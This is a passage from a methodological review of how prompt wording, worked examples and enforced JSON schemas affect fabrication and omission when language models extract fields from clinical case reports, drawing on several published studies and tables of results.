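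The rate for the global prompt probably has a different explanation. Nine of the ten combinations of model and version scored exactly 92.86%, which equals 13/14, and there are 14 categories. Five different models are unlikely to fabricate at an identical rate. Zhang and colleagues report that the global prompt led to malformed outputs, such as one that contained no extracted facts, only an "error" entry and an empty list for laboratory and imaging results. The scoring software could plausibly have marked 13 of the 14 categories as wrong by default for such outputs, in which case the rate would measure a formatting failure, but the study does not confirm this.

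The comparison also does not isolate the effect of telling a model not to guess, because the category prompts and the global prompt both asked for verbatim quotations or "clear deductions" and forbade assumptions. The prompts differed in how many categories the model had to handle at once and how complex the output was.

The two specialists later reviewed five outputs from Llama 3 8B, produced with worked examples and filtered sections. On a five-point scale, both gave 4 for the accuracy of key information and 4 for overall performance. They rated the severity of errors at 2, where lower is better, and wanted better handling of negative findings. The automatic "hallucination" rate for the same model and prompt was 53%. The specialists' ratings suggest that much of that 53% was harmless, but five outputs are too few to estimate how often the model fabricated a value. They also rated "tolerance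 for hallucination" at 4.5, which is hard to interpret because the results table lists it among the criteria where lower is better, while the text treats it as a strength.

### Adding an instruction not to guess

To measure the effect of an instruction, researchers have to run the same model on the same texts with and without it. Ebrahimzadeh and Salili did this for four models in *Not All Needles Are Found* (2026), using fiction instead of medical text. They inserted invented facts about the characters into Balzac's novels, so that the models could not answer from memory, and asked 30 questions at a time. The standard prompt asked for the most logical answer or a reasonable inference. The other version added strict instructions, such as to admit not knowing if the answer was not in the text.

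The literal extraction score measures correct answers about facts that the text stated word for word. A faithfulness score of 100% means the model fabricated no answers. Both scores are averages over many text lengths.

| Model | Faithfulness, without → with the instruction | Literal extraction, without → with |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 74.1% → 89.8% | 96.4% → 90.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 86.7% → 91.2% | 99.4% → 98.7% |
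| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.5% → 87.0% | 98.4% → 98.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 83.2% → 82.4% | 78.7% → 78.8% |

The instruction removed more than half of GPT-5 mini's fabrications but lowered its literal extraction by six percentage points. DeepSeek's fabrications fell less, with almost no loss of literal extraction. The other two models barely changed. GPT-5 mini also graded all the answers, including its own, which is a weakness of the design.

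*Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification* (Hintsanen, 2026) found a larger effect in three older OpenAI models with short, non-medical questions. Of 50 questions, ten had an answer in the accompanying text. For the other 40, the correct response was to abstain, because the answer was missing or two sources contradicted each other. Without an instruction to abstain when the evidence was insufficient, GPT-3.5 Turbo answered 25 of those 40, GPT-4o mini answered 19 and GPT-4o answered 15. With the instruction, GPT-3.5 Turbo answered two and the other two models abstained on all 40.

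Ten of the items paired a question with a text that was on the right topic but lacked the answer, much like the outcome field of the invented report. GPT-4o mini answered three of these without the instruction and none with it. With the instruction, however, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o each declined to answer one of the ten answerable questions. That 10% is a rough estimate because there were so few items.

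*Multi-model assurance analysis showing large language models are highly vulnerable* (Omar, Sorin and colleagues, 2025) tested whether six models would elaborate on a made-up laboratory test, sign or disease planted in each of 300 short patient histories. It measured elaboration on false input, so it is not evidence about extraction. On average, the models elaborated on the planted detail in 66% of outputs, and in 44% when the prompt included a caution. For GPT-4o, the caution lowered the rate from 53% to 23%. Setting the temperature to zero, which makes the software pick the most probable token at every step, brought no significant improvement. In a follow-up, *New Model, Old Risks?* (Omar, Agbareia and colleagues, 2025), GPT-5 adopted or elaborated on the planted detail in 65% of runs, but in fewer than 8% with a single cautionary prompt.

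Mount Sinai's *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation, Study Finds* describes the caution in the six-model test as one line reminding the model that the information provided might be inaccurate. In extraction, such a warning could lead the model to leave out the planted detail, even though a table that lists it copies the source faithfully. A value would be fabricated only if the model added something that is not in the text, such as invented features of the made-up disease. The experiments show that one sentence can greatly change how a model handles clinical text, but not that an instruction to use only the source reduces fabrication in a table.

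### Definitions, worked examples and separate prompts

In trial reports, describing the fields more clearly had a larger effect than asking the model to check its work. In *What level of automation is “good enough”?*, three models extracted data from 58 trials. The basic prompt already told them to report facts without inference or estimation. A customised version named the outcomes that each meta-analysis needed, such as bone density at the hip and lower spine. It raised recall by 14.8 percentage points on average and lowered precision by 0.8. Gemini 2.0 Flash found 76% of the statistical results, up from 45%, and its precision also rose. GPT-4o mini improved less, and its precision on those results fell from 86% to 81%.

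In the passages from anaesthesiology case reports, adding the formula for body mass index to the prompt corrected GPT-4's errors on that field, just as definitions had corrected its errors on sex. Kim and colleagues also tried leaving the prompt unchanged, running GPT-3.5 five times and keeping the first answer other than "none". This raised its score on the 37 passages that required a calculation from 65% to 86%. The method worked because every one of those passages had an answer. If a case report lacked the information, one fabricated value in five attempts would be enough to fill the field. If a model fabricated a value in 10% of attempts, and the attempts were independent, the method would fill 41% of such fields.

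Worked examples mainly help a model find more of the values in a text. Karim and Uzuner (2026), in *MasonNLP at MEDIQA-SYNUR 2026*, extracted up to 193 types of observation from synthetic conversations between nurses and patients. For each conversation, their software added the most similar conversations from a training set to the prompt, along with their correct answers. With the full list of fields, recall rose from 73% to 82% for GPT-5.2 and from 53% to 68% for Llama 4 Scout. Llama's precision also improved, but GPT-5.2's fell from 82% to 79%. For every 100 observations in the reference answers, GPT-5.2 returned about nine more correct values and six more incorrect ones. Some of the incorrect values will be fabrications, but the scores do not show how many.

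Examples do not help with every task. *Med-HEAL* (2026) used them for questions about hospital discharge summaries, and similar examples brought little or no improvement for any model. Prompts with targeted examples and a step in which the model criticised its own answer gave modest gains. This may be partly because these questions call for clinical reasoning, whereas a table calls for a consistent format, which examples can show.

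CaseReportBench makes the case for extracting one category at a time look stronger than it is, because its global prompt failed on formatting. *Using reasoning LLMs to extract SDOH events from clinical notes* (2026) offers a fairer comparison, using social determinants of health such as housing and employment. A separate prompt for each determinant had the highest recall, at 0.810. A single prompt for all of them had slightly lower recall but the best F1 score, at 0.806, so it must have been more precise. For a long list of fields, a reasonable compromise is to group related ones, such as a drug with its dose and duration, so that the model does not separate facts that belong together.

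### Rewording the prompt and asking for a second look

Changes to a prompt's style seem to matter less than changes to its content. In *Understanding contraceptive switching rationales from real world clinical notes*, Miao, Williams and colleagues (2025) tested six GPT-4 prompts on 93 clinical notes, varying the background information given to the model and the output format. F1 scores ranged from 0.817 to 0.849 for identifying the contraceptive a patient started and from 0.827 to 0.881 for the one she stopped, with no significant difference between prompts. A clinical reviewer found hallucinated content in 2.2% of the reasons for switching that the best prompt produced.

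That is two of 93 notes (95% confidence interval about 0.3% to 7.6%). The reviewer checked only one of the six prompts for hallucination, so the study's results can't be used to rank them by fabrication rate.

Oami and colleagues tested two common additions to their original prompt for sepsis trials. One put "Let's think step by step" at the start. The other asked the model to find problems in its first answer and improve it. For background information, neither addition changed any model's share of error-free entries by more than about three and a half percentage points. The only large change was in trial outcomes, where Gemini 1.5 Pro's share rose from 28% to 63% after it reviewed its answer. Gemini had started far behind the other two models, and both figures have wide confidence intervals.

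Fabrications were too rare in that study to support a firm conclusion. In the first of three sessions, Gemini 1.5 Pro fabricated 11 of 504 background entries with the original prompt, four with the step-by-step prompt and one after self-review. ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3 Sonnet each fabricated one to three entries, whichever prompt they used. Processing took roughly twice as long or longer with self-review. In *What level of automation is “good enough”?*, self-review raised recall by 1.8 points and precision by 0.1. A model that reviews its own answer may repeat the misreading that produced it, which is one reason some researchers use a second model for the review.

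### The cost in omissions

A cautious instruction can make the model omit stated values, so it is more useful when the reports leave many fields unanswered. The GPT-5 mini results illustrate this tradeoff if the faithfulness score reflects performance on absent fields and the literal extraction score reflects performance on stated ones. On that assumption, the instruction cuts fabrication from 26% to 10% of absent fields but raises the share of stated values that the model misses or gets wrong from 4% to 10%.

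| In 100 fields | Fabricated values, without → with the instruction | Stated values missed or wrong, without → with |
|---|---|---|
| 20 stated, 80 absent | 21 → 8 | 1 → 2 |
| 60 stated, 40 absent | 10 → 4 | 2 → 6 |
| 90 stated, 10 absent | 3 → 1 | 3 → 9 |

The top row resembles the sarcoma abstracts, where most fields had no answer. In that row, the instruction prevents 13 fabricated values but causes one more value to be lost. In the bottom row, it does more harm than good unless a fabricated value is several times as harmful as a missing one. That may be true of an outcome in a review of 20 patients, but it is less likely for a drug list that a person will check anyway.

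The instruction may harm extraction from case reports less than these figures suggest. GPT-5 mini's losses were worst in very long texts. When the text filled its input limit of 272,000 tokens, the instruction lowered literal extraction from 89% to 72%. The shortest texts in the experiment were a tenth of that length, and case reports are usually far shorter still.

Omissions happen in short texts too. In Kim and colleagues' study, GPT-3.5 entered "none" for sex in 14 of the 16 passages that contained the word "man". Every error on sex and body mass index was an omission, so stricter wording could only have made the results worse, and definitions were the right remedy. A researcher can write separate instructions for each field, with a strict rule for dose and outcome and a more lenient one for information that nearly every report includes.

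### Whether a gain carries over to another model

Results for one model do not reliably predict results for another. The instruction that removed more than half of GPT-5 mini's fabrications had almost no effect on Gemini 2.5 Flash. In another test, Hintsanen gave models 100 questions with no accompanying text and an instruction to abstain. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini abstained every time, but GPT-3.5 Turbo did so only 62 times. Newer models are also not always more careful by default. GPT-5 accepted planted details more often than GPT-4o when the prompt had no caution, but less often when it had one.

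The same change can help one model and hurt another. Karim and Uzuner replaced the full list of 193 fields with a shorter list of those likely to be relevant to the conversation. Without worked examples, this raised the F1 score of Llama 4 Scout from 61% to 69%. For GPT-5.2, it raised recall by ten points but cut precision from 82% to 70%, so about 30% of the values it returned were wrong.

Definitions have helped most consistently across models. In the trial reports, customised prompts raised the recall of all three models by 13 to 18 percentage points, and in the case report passages definitions helped both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. This is probably because a definition supplies information that no model could have guessed, such as which outcomes a review needs. An instruction to be cautious, by contrast, changes how readily a model abstains, and models already differ in how readily they do so.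 This explanation fits the results, but it rests on a handful of experiments whose newest models date from late 2025.

A researcher who changes models should repeat the comparison, with and without the instruction, on the project's own reports. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the fabrication rate from 10% to 5%, the test needs about 435 fields per prompt whose values are absent from the reports. Running both prompts on the same fields usually reduces that number. The test should also include fields whose values the reports do state, because otherwise a prompt that makes the model leave everything blank would appear perfect.

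The reasoning setting can matter as much as the choice of model, especially when a prompt demands an answer. In *Distortion Instead of Hallucination*, Niimi (2026) asked GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash to list from memory ten journal articles on each of 25 computer science topics, and told them that "all fields must be filled in". Many well-known papers on these topics appeared only at conferences. With little or no reasoning, the models listed real papers that were not journal articles in 75% and 66% of entries. With reasoning, these rates fell to 13% and 26%, but the models more often invented papers or altered the details of real ones to make them look like journal articles. Each of these two faults affected 11% to 13% of entries.

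The task involved recall, not extraction, so the percentages do not apply to case reports. The conflict still applies, because a prompt that requires a complete row leaves the model no correct way to report a missing value. Even if the prompt does not require a complete row, a required field in the JSON schema can override an instruction to leave unknown values empty.

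## Binding the output to a JSON schema

A model may not follow a prompt's instruction to return a complete row with an escape value in every empty cell. A JSON schema turns part of that instruction into rules about the form of the output, which software can check or enforce.

### A schema for the invented report

JSON is a text format that stores data as named fields with values. The schema below covers a few fields of the invented report and allows only two outcomes, to keep a later calculation simple.

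```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "age": {"type": ["integer", "null"], "description": "Age in years"},
    "falls": {"type": "string", "enum": ["yes", "no", "not reported"]},
    "drugs": {
      "type": "array",
      "items": {
        "type": "object",
        "properties": {
          "name": {"type": "string"},
          "dose": {"type": ["string", "null"]}
        },
        "required": ["name", "dose"],
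        "additionalProperties": false
      }
    },
    "outcome": {
      "type": ["string", "null"],
      "enum": ["recovered", "died", null]
    }
  },
  "required": ["age", "falls", "drugs", "outcome"],
  "additionalProperties": false
}
```

Each field has a type, such as integer (a whole number), string (text), array (a list) or object (a group of named fields). The drug list is an array of objects, so each drug has its own dose. The keyword `enum` limits a field to a fixed list of values, such as "yes", "no" and "not reported" for falls. A `description` is a good place for the field's definition, though it doesn't restrict the output.

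The `required` list names the fields that must appear in the output. A required field can still be null if its type allows it. For extraction, it usually makes sense to require every field and give each one a value for missing information, such as null, so that the model has to answer explicitly for every field. Setting `additionalProperties` to false forbids any field that the schema does not name.

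The outcome field includes null in both `type` and `enum` because a value has to satisfy both keywords. Under the JSON Schema standard, adding null to `type` has no effect if `enum` leaves it out. An example in OpenAI's developer guide *Structured Outputs* allows a temperature unit to be a string or null but lists only "F" and "C", so a standard validator would reject null.

The correct output for the invented report is:

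```json
{
  "age": 61,
  "falls": "no",
  "drugs": [
    {"name": "haloperidol", "dose": null},
    {"name": "lisinopril", "dose": null}
  ],
  "outcome": null
}
```

An output with "5 mg" as the dose of haloperidol and "recovered" as the outcome would satisfy the schema just as well.

### Four levels of enforcement

Researchers who report using a JSON schema may mean any of four things. The weakest is *asking for JSON in the prompt*, whose success depends on the model and the size of the schema. Geng, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *JSONSchemaBench*, collected 9,558 schemas, mostly from real software projects, and tested a very small model, Llama 3.2 1B, with an instruction and two examples but no enforcement. The model's output followed 65% of the schemas with 10 to 30 fields, but only 13% of those with 100 to 500.

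*JSON mode*, which OpenAI introduced in 2023, guarantees that the output is valid JSON, but not that it has the right fields. It would allow a reply such as `{"patient": "older woman", "status": "fine"}`. OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024) announced a stricter feature that makes the output follow a given schema.

*Validating and asking again* works with any model. Software compares the reply with the schema and repeats the request if they don't match, often with the error message attached. This takes extra requests and may fail several times in a row, but every reply that passes has the right form.

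*Constrained decoding* prevents malformed output instead of catching it afterwards, by blocking every token that would break the schema.

### How constrained decoding works

The software first translates the schema into a grammar, a set of rules about what may follow what. Before picking each token, it takes two extra steps:

1. It works out which tokens the grammar allows next, given the output so far.
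2. It sets the probability of each forbidden token to zero and rescales the others so that they add up to 1.

Red Hat (2025), describing vLLM, a program for running open-weight models, explains that the allowed tokens change as the output grows. For the invented report, the age can begin with a digit, a minus sign or null, and the outcome can begin only with null or the quotation mark that opens "recovered" or "died".

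Suppose the model reaches the outcome field and gives a probability of 0.60 to "not stated", 0.25 to "recovered", 0.10 to null and 0.05 to "died". The table shows the results under two versions of the schema.

| Answer | Without a schema | Only "recovered" and "died" legal | Null also legal |
|---|---|---|---|
| "not stated" | 60% | blocked | blocked |
| "recovered" | 25% | 83% | 62.5% |
| null | 10% | blocked | 25% |
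| "died" | 5% | 17% | 12.5% |

Without a schema, the model abstains 70% of the time by answering "not stated" or null. If the schema allows only "recovered" and "died", the model fabricates an outcome every time. The probability of "recovered" rises from 0.25 to about 0.83, because it is divided by 0.30, the combined probability of the two allowed answers.

Allowing null only partly solves the problem. The software still blocks "not stated", the model's most likely way of abstaining, and redistributes its 60% probability among the allowed answers in proportion to their original probabilities. If the software always picks the most probable answer, it picks "recovered" whether or not the schema allows null.

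The table treats each answer as a single token. In practice, the software applies the schema one token at a time, which can make null even less likely. Suppose the opening quotation mark is its own token. All three text answers begin with it, so the first token is a quotation mark with 90% probability or null with 10%. The schema allows both. The software blocks "not stated" only after the quotation mark, when null is no longer possible. The final probabilities are 75% for "recovered", 15% for "died" and 10% for null.

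The schema's list of allowed answers should include the wording the model tends to use when a value is missing. If the list includes "not stated" alongside the other three answers, the software doesn't block it, and the model abstains as often as it would without a schema. The prompt and the schema should therefore use the same wording for missing values.

Validating the output and retrying does not solve this problem. If the schema accepts only "recovered" and "died", the software rejects every abstention and repeats the request. If the attempts are independent, the reply that passes will be "recovered" 83% of the time, the same as with constrained decoding.

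### Valid form and correct values

When constrained decoding works as intended, the output has every required field, each value has the right type, and fields with a closed list of options contain only those options. But no step compares the values with the case report, and a rule about the format of diagnosis codes will accept a nonexistent code that matches the format.

Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, measured separately whether function calls were valid in form and whether they were correct. In a function call, a model chooses a function and fills in its arguments. Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B always produced valid calls without enforcement, and enforcing the schema left their shares of correct calls at 55.5% and 54.5%. For Qwen3 8B, enforcement raised the share of valid calls from 84.5% to 100%, but the share of correct calls rose only from 52% to 57.5%. That gain probably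 came from calls that already had the right content but that the software could not read.

Chavan (2026), in *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs*, found a similar gap in five small models on 14 non-medical tasks. Between 79% and 100% of each model's outputs matched the schema before enforcement, and all of them matched with it. Enforcement also corrected some values that had been wrong in form. Two models had written the prices on a receipt as text, such as "$4.98", and the constraint made them write the correct numbers.

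Outputs that fit the schema still contained errors in content. One task required a web search followed by an email. Qwen3 0.6B only ever requested the search, which the schema allowed. Llama 3.2 1B requested both and received full marks, although the body of its email read "1. 2. 3. 4. 5." A text field in an extraction schema could contain similar filler and still be valid.

Enforcing a schema can coincide with a drop in accuracy that validity checks do not detect. Ray (2026), in *The Constraint Tax*, had Qwen2.5 1.5B turn 200 meeting requests into calendar entries. Every output matched the schema with or without enforcement, but 91.5% of entries were correct without enforcement and 48% with it. Of the 104 wrong entries under enforcement, 102 were wrong only in the duration. For example, a request for a 30-minute meeting became a valid entry for 180 minutes. This resembles an extraction error,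 because the request stated the duration and the output contradicted it.

### Whether enforcement lowers accuracy

Ray also tested three models with fewer than two billion parameters on arithmetic, logic and similar tasks. Enforcing a schema with only an answer field raised the share of valid outputs from 61.5% to 100%, but lowered the share of correct answers from 19.7% to 11%. Many of the correct answers without enforcement came in unusable JSON, so the share of answers that were both correct and usable fell only from 12% to 11%. One of the three models became more accurate with enforcement.

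Verma measured the effects of asking for JSON and enforcing it separately, using 200 school mathematics problems. Asking for JSON raised the accuracy of two models by 4.2 and 5.7 percentage points and lowered that of a third by 3.4. Enforcing JSON then lowered accuracy by 1.2 points for Qwen3 8B, 4.4 points for gpt-oss-20b (a less reliable estimate) and 25.3 points for Llama 3.1 8B. In a separate test of the Qwen and Llama models, enforcement reduced throughput by about 5% to 21%.

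Geng and colleagues found that constraints did not reduce the same Llama model's accuracy. On problems from the same mathematics collection, it scored 80.1% without constraints and between 81.6% and 83.8% with four different constraint engines. On two other reasoning tasks, the engines raised its score by at most 3.3 points and never lowered it.

Differences in the schemas may explain some of this disagreement. Geng and colleagues' schema had a reasoning field before the answer field, so the model could work through the problem first. Ray's schema allowed only the answer. The prompts, models and software also differed between the studies, so it is unclear how much the reasoning field contributed.

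*The Hidden Cost of Structure* (Schall and de Melo, 2025) compared 11 models and found that output constraints often made models trained to follow instructions worse at generating text, while their classification performance remained stable. The researchers attribute the losses to constraints that push a model towards less probable wording. Choosing "yes", "no" or "not reported" for falls is a kind of classification, so such fields are probably at less risk than free-text fields.

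None of these tests used case reports, and most used models much smaller than the best ones now available. A researcher can measure the effect on accuracy by running a sample of reports with and without schema enforcement. If accuracy falls, Ray recommends letting the model answer without the schema and converting its answer afterwards. In the calendar test, this approach scored 91.5%, the same as unenforced output, because Ray's software repackaged those same answers. The test does not show how well a second model would do the conversion.

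For extraction, a simpler precaution is to put the field for the supporting quotation before the field for the value, so the model has to select its evidence before it gives the value.

### Enforced schemas in medical extraction

In 2024, some open-weight models could not produce usable JSON unless the format was enforced. Wiest, Ferber and colleagues (2024), in *Privacy-preserving large language models for structured medical information retrieval*, used Llama 2 to find five features, including confusion and ascites (fluid in the abdomen), in 500 patient histories from a US hospital. When they asked for JSON without enforcing it, the model left out brackets and wrote characters that broke the format. They then enforced a grammar that required an excerpt from the history, followed by "true" or "false".

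The grammar fixed the format, but the smallest version of the model still fabricated findings. For one patient, it wrote "She had confusion present at admission", although the history did not mention confusion. Only 16% of the patients it marked as having ascites had it, compared with 71% and 44% for the two larger versions. The grammar could require an excerpt but could not check that the words came from the history.

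*Uncertainty-Aware Structured Data Extraction from Full CMR Reports via Distilled LLMs* (Yu, Martin and colleagues, 2026) compared free output with output forced to follow a JSON schema on heart MRI reports. The schema had 52 fields, such as blood pressure and the volume of each heart chamber, and used null for anything a report did not contain. The test set had 220 reports, which gave 11,440 values.

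| | gpt-oss-20b, free → enforced | Llama 3.2 1B, free → enforced |
|---|---|---|
| Values lost to invalid output | 780 → 156 | 4,004 → 0 |
| Values taken from another field | 104 → 186 | 1,432 → 5,634 |
| Omissions | 166 → 102 | 2,519 → 162 |
| Values off by up to 10% | 5 → 6 | 590 → 163 |
| Accuracy | 90.8% → 96.1% | 25.3% → 47.9% |

The counts in the first row are all multiples of 52, which suggests that each report with invalid output counted as 52 errors. If so, gpt-oss-20b failed on 15 reports without enforcement and on three with it. Constrained decoding can shape an answer only once the model begins to write it. Yu and colleagues explain that even with the schema enforced, the model sometimes looped in its reasoning until it ran out of tokens and never produced valid JSON.

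For Llama 3.2 1B, enforcing the schema eliminated invalid output and nearly doubled accuracy, but it also nearly quadrupled the number of values taken from another field, to about half of all values. Some of the increase came from reports whose output had previously been unreadable. The model also omitted far fewer values, perhaps because it filled fields it would otherwise have left out. Misplaced values are worse than missing ones because a reader can see that a value is missing but may not notice a measurement in the wrong field. The study has no separate category for values that appear nowhere in the report, so its figures do not show how many values the model invented.

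After Yu and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 1B on this task, it made only 40 errors, so the schema was not too difficult for a model that small.

In *LEAF*, Luo, Ding and colleagues (2026) used constrained decoding in vLLM to extract 35 symptoms from 3,253 Chinese-medicine records of patients with respiratory disease. For each symptom, three models had to choose between present, absent and not mentioned. The models returned valid JSON for 96% to 100% of the records, although constrained decoding might be expected to produce it every time. In an initial sample, one model sometimes wrapped its output in formatting marks that the researchers had to strip.

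The schema distinguished absent symptoms from unmentioned ones, but Luo and colleagues coded both as 0 before their analysis. They had no expert reference answers, and compared the models by how well the extracted symptoms predicted the diagnosis in the record. The study therefore measured the validity of the output, but not how many of the extracted symptoms were in the records.

### What current services enforce

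OpenAI and Anthropic both enforce schemas that developers supply, but they support different parts of the JSON Schema standard. The table compares OpenAI's guide with Anthropic's *Structured outputs*.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Optional fields | none, since every field must be required | up to 24 per request |
| Fields that allow null as a second type | supported | up to 16 per request, including other fields with several types |
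| Range for a number, such as age 0 to 120 | supported, except in fine-tuned models | not supported |
| Minimum number of items in a list | supported, except in fine-tuned models | only 0 or 1 |
| Order of fields in the output | same as in the schema | required fields first, then optional ones |

Gemini models also follow a supplied schema, and Google's *Structured outputs* recommends the feature for data extraction. *Improving Structured Outputs in the Gemini API* reports that an update added support for null and numeric ranges, and that models from Gemini 2.5 onwards keep the fields in the order of the schema. For open-weight models, vLLM can enforce a schema with either of two engines, XGrammar or Guidance, according to its *Structured Outputs*.

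If each of the 53 fields in the sarcoma study allowed null as a second type, Anthropic's limit on such fields would force a researcher to split the schema across at least four requests. A closed list of strings that includes "not reported" avoids this problem because it has only one type. Anthropic also puts an optional quotation after a required value, so both fields should be required if the quotation is to come first.

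OpenAI and Anthropic both say that output may still break the schema if the model refuses a request for safety reasons or reaches its token limit. Anthropic also does not guarantee the capitalisation of values in a closed list, so a table might contain both "not reported" and "Not reported". Software that counts missing values should treat both forms as the same answer.

Constraint engines also have gaps: an engine that cannot handle a rule can reject the schema or accept it without enforcing that rule. In early 2025, Geng and colleagues found that OpenAI accepted only 30% of the schemas with 10 to 30 fields, but produced matching output for 97% of those it accepted. XGrammar accepted 91% and produced matching output for 87% of those. In a separate test of 45 groups of schema features, XGrammar allowed some invalid output in 38 groups, while Guidance did so in only one.

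The engines may have improved since then, but it is still worth running a standard validator on every output. The validator can also check rules that the provider does not support, such as a plausible range for age.

OpenAI warns that its models always try to follow the schema, which can cause hallucinations when the input is completely unrelated to it. The company suggests telling the model to return empty values in such cases. A case report is rarely unrelated to the whole schema, but the same problem can arise when the report lacks the information for a single required field.

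## When the schema makes the model invent a value

The correct entry for tremor type in the invented report is "not reported", because the clinicians wrote only "tremor". Suppose a researcher leaves that answer out of the schema and also sets a minimum length for the drug list:

```json
"tremor_type": {"type": "string", "enum": ["rest", "postural", "kinetic"]},
"drugs": {"type": "array", "items": {"type": "string"}, "minItems": 3}
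```

If both fields are required, no valid output is accurate. Under constrained decoding, the model has to output one of the three tremor types, probably "rest". The keyword `minItems` sets the minimum number of entries in a list. If it is set to 3, the model has to add a third entry even though the report names only haloperidol and lisinopril. That entry could be a drug that doctors often prescribe for parkinsonism, or a phrase from the report that isn't a drug, such as "rigidity".

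If the software does not enforce the schema, the model can still return an accurate answer that breaks it. Two 2026 studies measured how often models do this and how often they invent a value instead.

### The same question in three formats

In *PhantomFill*, Usman (2026) asked thirteen models how people had reacted to a social media post. The input gave the number of likes and replies (for example, 12,400 and 870) but not the text of any reply, so any concrete description of the reaction was a fabrication.

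Each model answered in three formats. The first was free text. The second was a JSON schema in which every field also accepted an escape value, either "insufficient_evidence" or null. The third was a schema without escape values, which required a sentiment from a closed list, a minimum number of themes and a representative quotation. The prompt described the schemas, but no software enforced them. Most models had 40 trials per format. The table shows the share of outputs with a fabricated reaction.

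| Model | Free text | Schema with escape values | Schema without |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 9% | 13% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55% | 58% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98% | 90% | 90% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 88% | 60% | 100% |
| Gemma 4 e4B | 65% | 92% | 100% |
| Seven other open-weight models | 82–100% | 98–100% | 100% |

GPT-5.5 shows the effect most clearly. It fabricated 1 of 40 answers in free text, none when it could use an escape value, and all 40 when it had no escape value. Haiku and Opus fabricated less in the last column mainly because they broke the format. Haiku replied in prose in all 40 trials and Opus in 39 of 53, and a program that expects JSON would have failed on those replies.

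The last column mostly measures how often a model follows the format, because almost any valid answer is a fabrication when the schema has no escape values. The schema cannot explain most of the fabrication by open-weight models, whose rates were already 65% to 100% in free text. Only one of the thirteen models went from almost never fabricating to always doing so.

The middle column is more useful to a researcher designing a schema. Adding escape values worked for GPT-5.5 and, in most trials, for Opus. All nine open-weight models still fabricated in at least 60% of trials. Usman then enforced the schema with escape values on five of them. In about 200 trials, these five never used an escape value for the sentiment, the themes or the quotation. They used one 12 times for the level of controversy, in outputs that had already described a reaction nobody had recorded. The software allowed escape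 values throughout, but the models gave fabricated answers a higher probability.

### Closed lists and free-text fields

Usman's second test used 20 customer support tickets for calls that nobody had transcribed. GPT-5.5 again fabricated nothing in free text or when the schema included escape values. Without escape values, it invented the customer's mood, which it had to choose from a closed list, in all 20 trials. In one, it entered "frustrated" for a high-priority ticket from someone who had made contact three times before. It invented complaints in three trials but never invented a quotation. The quotation field accepted any text, so the model could write "no quote available" there.

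A case report may not state the tremor type or outcome that an extraction schema requires. Closed lists looked safer than free text in the comparison by Schall and de Melo, but without an option such as "not reported", they leave a model no way to indicate that the information is missing.

The fabrication rate also depended on the subject. Sonnet fabricated the public's reaction in 90% of trials but refused to fill in any of the 20 untranscribed tickets. GPT-5.5 and the three Claude models filled in every field correctly when the tickets included a transcript, so their refusals were not due to general caution.

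PhantomFill has a single author, uses artificial, non-medical inputs, and tested models that newer ones have since replaced. Its inputs also contain nothing that answers the question, whereas a case report usually answers part of it. The percentages are therefore weak evidence of how often a model would fabricate a tremor type.

### Lists with a minimum length

*Padding to k* (Barali and Paudel, 2026) used 558 short, real documents from nine annotated sets, including emails, receipts, job advertisements and passages from case reports. The documents contained some of the requested items, but often fewer than requested. The researchers checked the list of correct items for each document and registered their analysis plan before the full experiment.

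Eight open-weight models received an instruction to list all the items and a schema that set either a minimum count, a maximum count or no count. The table covers counts of three and five. A list is too long if it has more entries than the document has correct items. The first column includes only documents with fewer items than the stated count.

| Condition | Lists that are too long | Correct items missed |
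|---|---|---|
| No count | 34.5% | 17.0% |
| Maximum in the schema | 35.7% | 20.9% |
| Minimum in the schema, not enforced | 55.4% | 18.2% |
| The same, with a line allowing fewer items | 31.0% | 24.3% |
| Minimum enforced | 90.1% | 8.6% |
| The same, with "N/A" allowed | 51.0% | 13.6% |

About a third of the lists were too long even without a count, which reflects ordinary extraction errors. A minimum that the software did not enforce added about 21 percentage points. It did not lengthen lists when the document already had enough items, so the extra entries filled places for which the document had no items. The 90.1% rate with enforcement is less surprising, because enforcement rules out almost every shorter list.

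The models read 70 case report passages of three to eight sentences each and had to list the drugs the patient had received. An unenforced minimum raised the share of overlong lists by 15.2 percentage points (95% confidence interval 11.4 to 19.1) and the average list length by 0.28 entries. The effect was smaller than in most of the other sets.

One passage mentioned an ACE inhibitor, a diuretic and a beta-blocker, but the schema required at least five drugs. Ministral 3 14B listed those three and added "coronary angiography contrast agent (if applicable)" and sedation or anaesthesia for a heart biopsy. The passage supports neither addition, though both sound plausible for a patient with heart disease.

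Only some padding is invented in this way. Across the nine sets, an automatic comparison classified 63% of the extra entries as real text of the wrong kind, such as a symptom or a test in a drug list, and about 30% as invented. Correcting these results against the researchers' own labels lowered the invented share to 23%. A search of the report would find the text of the wrong kind. Nearly half of the extra entries (47%) appeared word for word in their source.

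Requiring at least one entry in a list can make the model invent a drug when a case report names none. Researchers are more likely to set this minimum than a higher one. In the JSONSchemaBench collection of real schemas, 7.7% require at least one entry in a list of text values or objects, and 0.3% require two or more. On 105 documents with no correct items, the models returned at least one entry in 35% of outputs with no required count, 42% with an unenforced minimum of one, and 82% with an enforced one.

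Barali and Paudel tested no proprietary models in their main experiment or in a further comparison of hosted models. Each entry in their lists was a single piece of text. Requiring a dose for each drug in a list could do more damage, because a model that listed a drug the patient never took would also have to supply a dose for it.

### Repairing a list that is too long

The simplest fix is to tell the model that a shorter list is acceptable. Barali and Paudel added the line "If the document contains fewer than k, list all available ones", where k is the minimum. With this line, the share of lists that were too long was slightly lower than when the prompt gave no count, but the models also missed more correct items. Four larger hosted models still listed 0.3 to 0.5 more entries than without a count.

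When the schema enforces a minimum number of entries, allowing "N/A" only partly solves the problem. The model can use "N/A" instead of inventing a value, but 51% of lists still contained too many entries other than "N/A". The two smallest models hardly used it and padded 83% and 90% of their lists. On the medication lists, allowing "N/A" removed an average of 0.57 surplus entries for each place that the passage could not fill, about the same as in the full collection.

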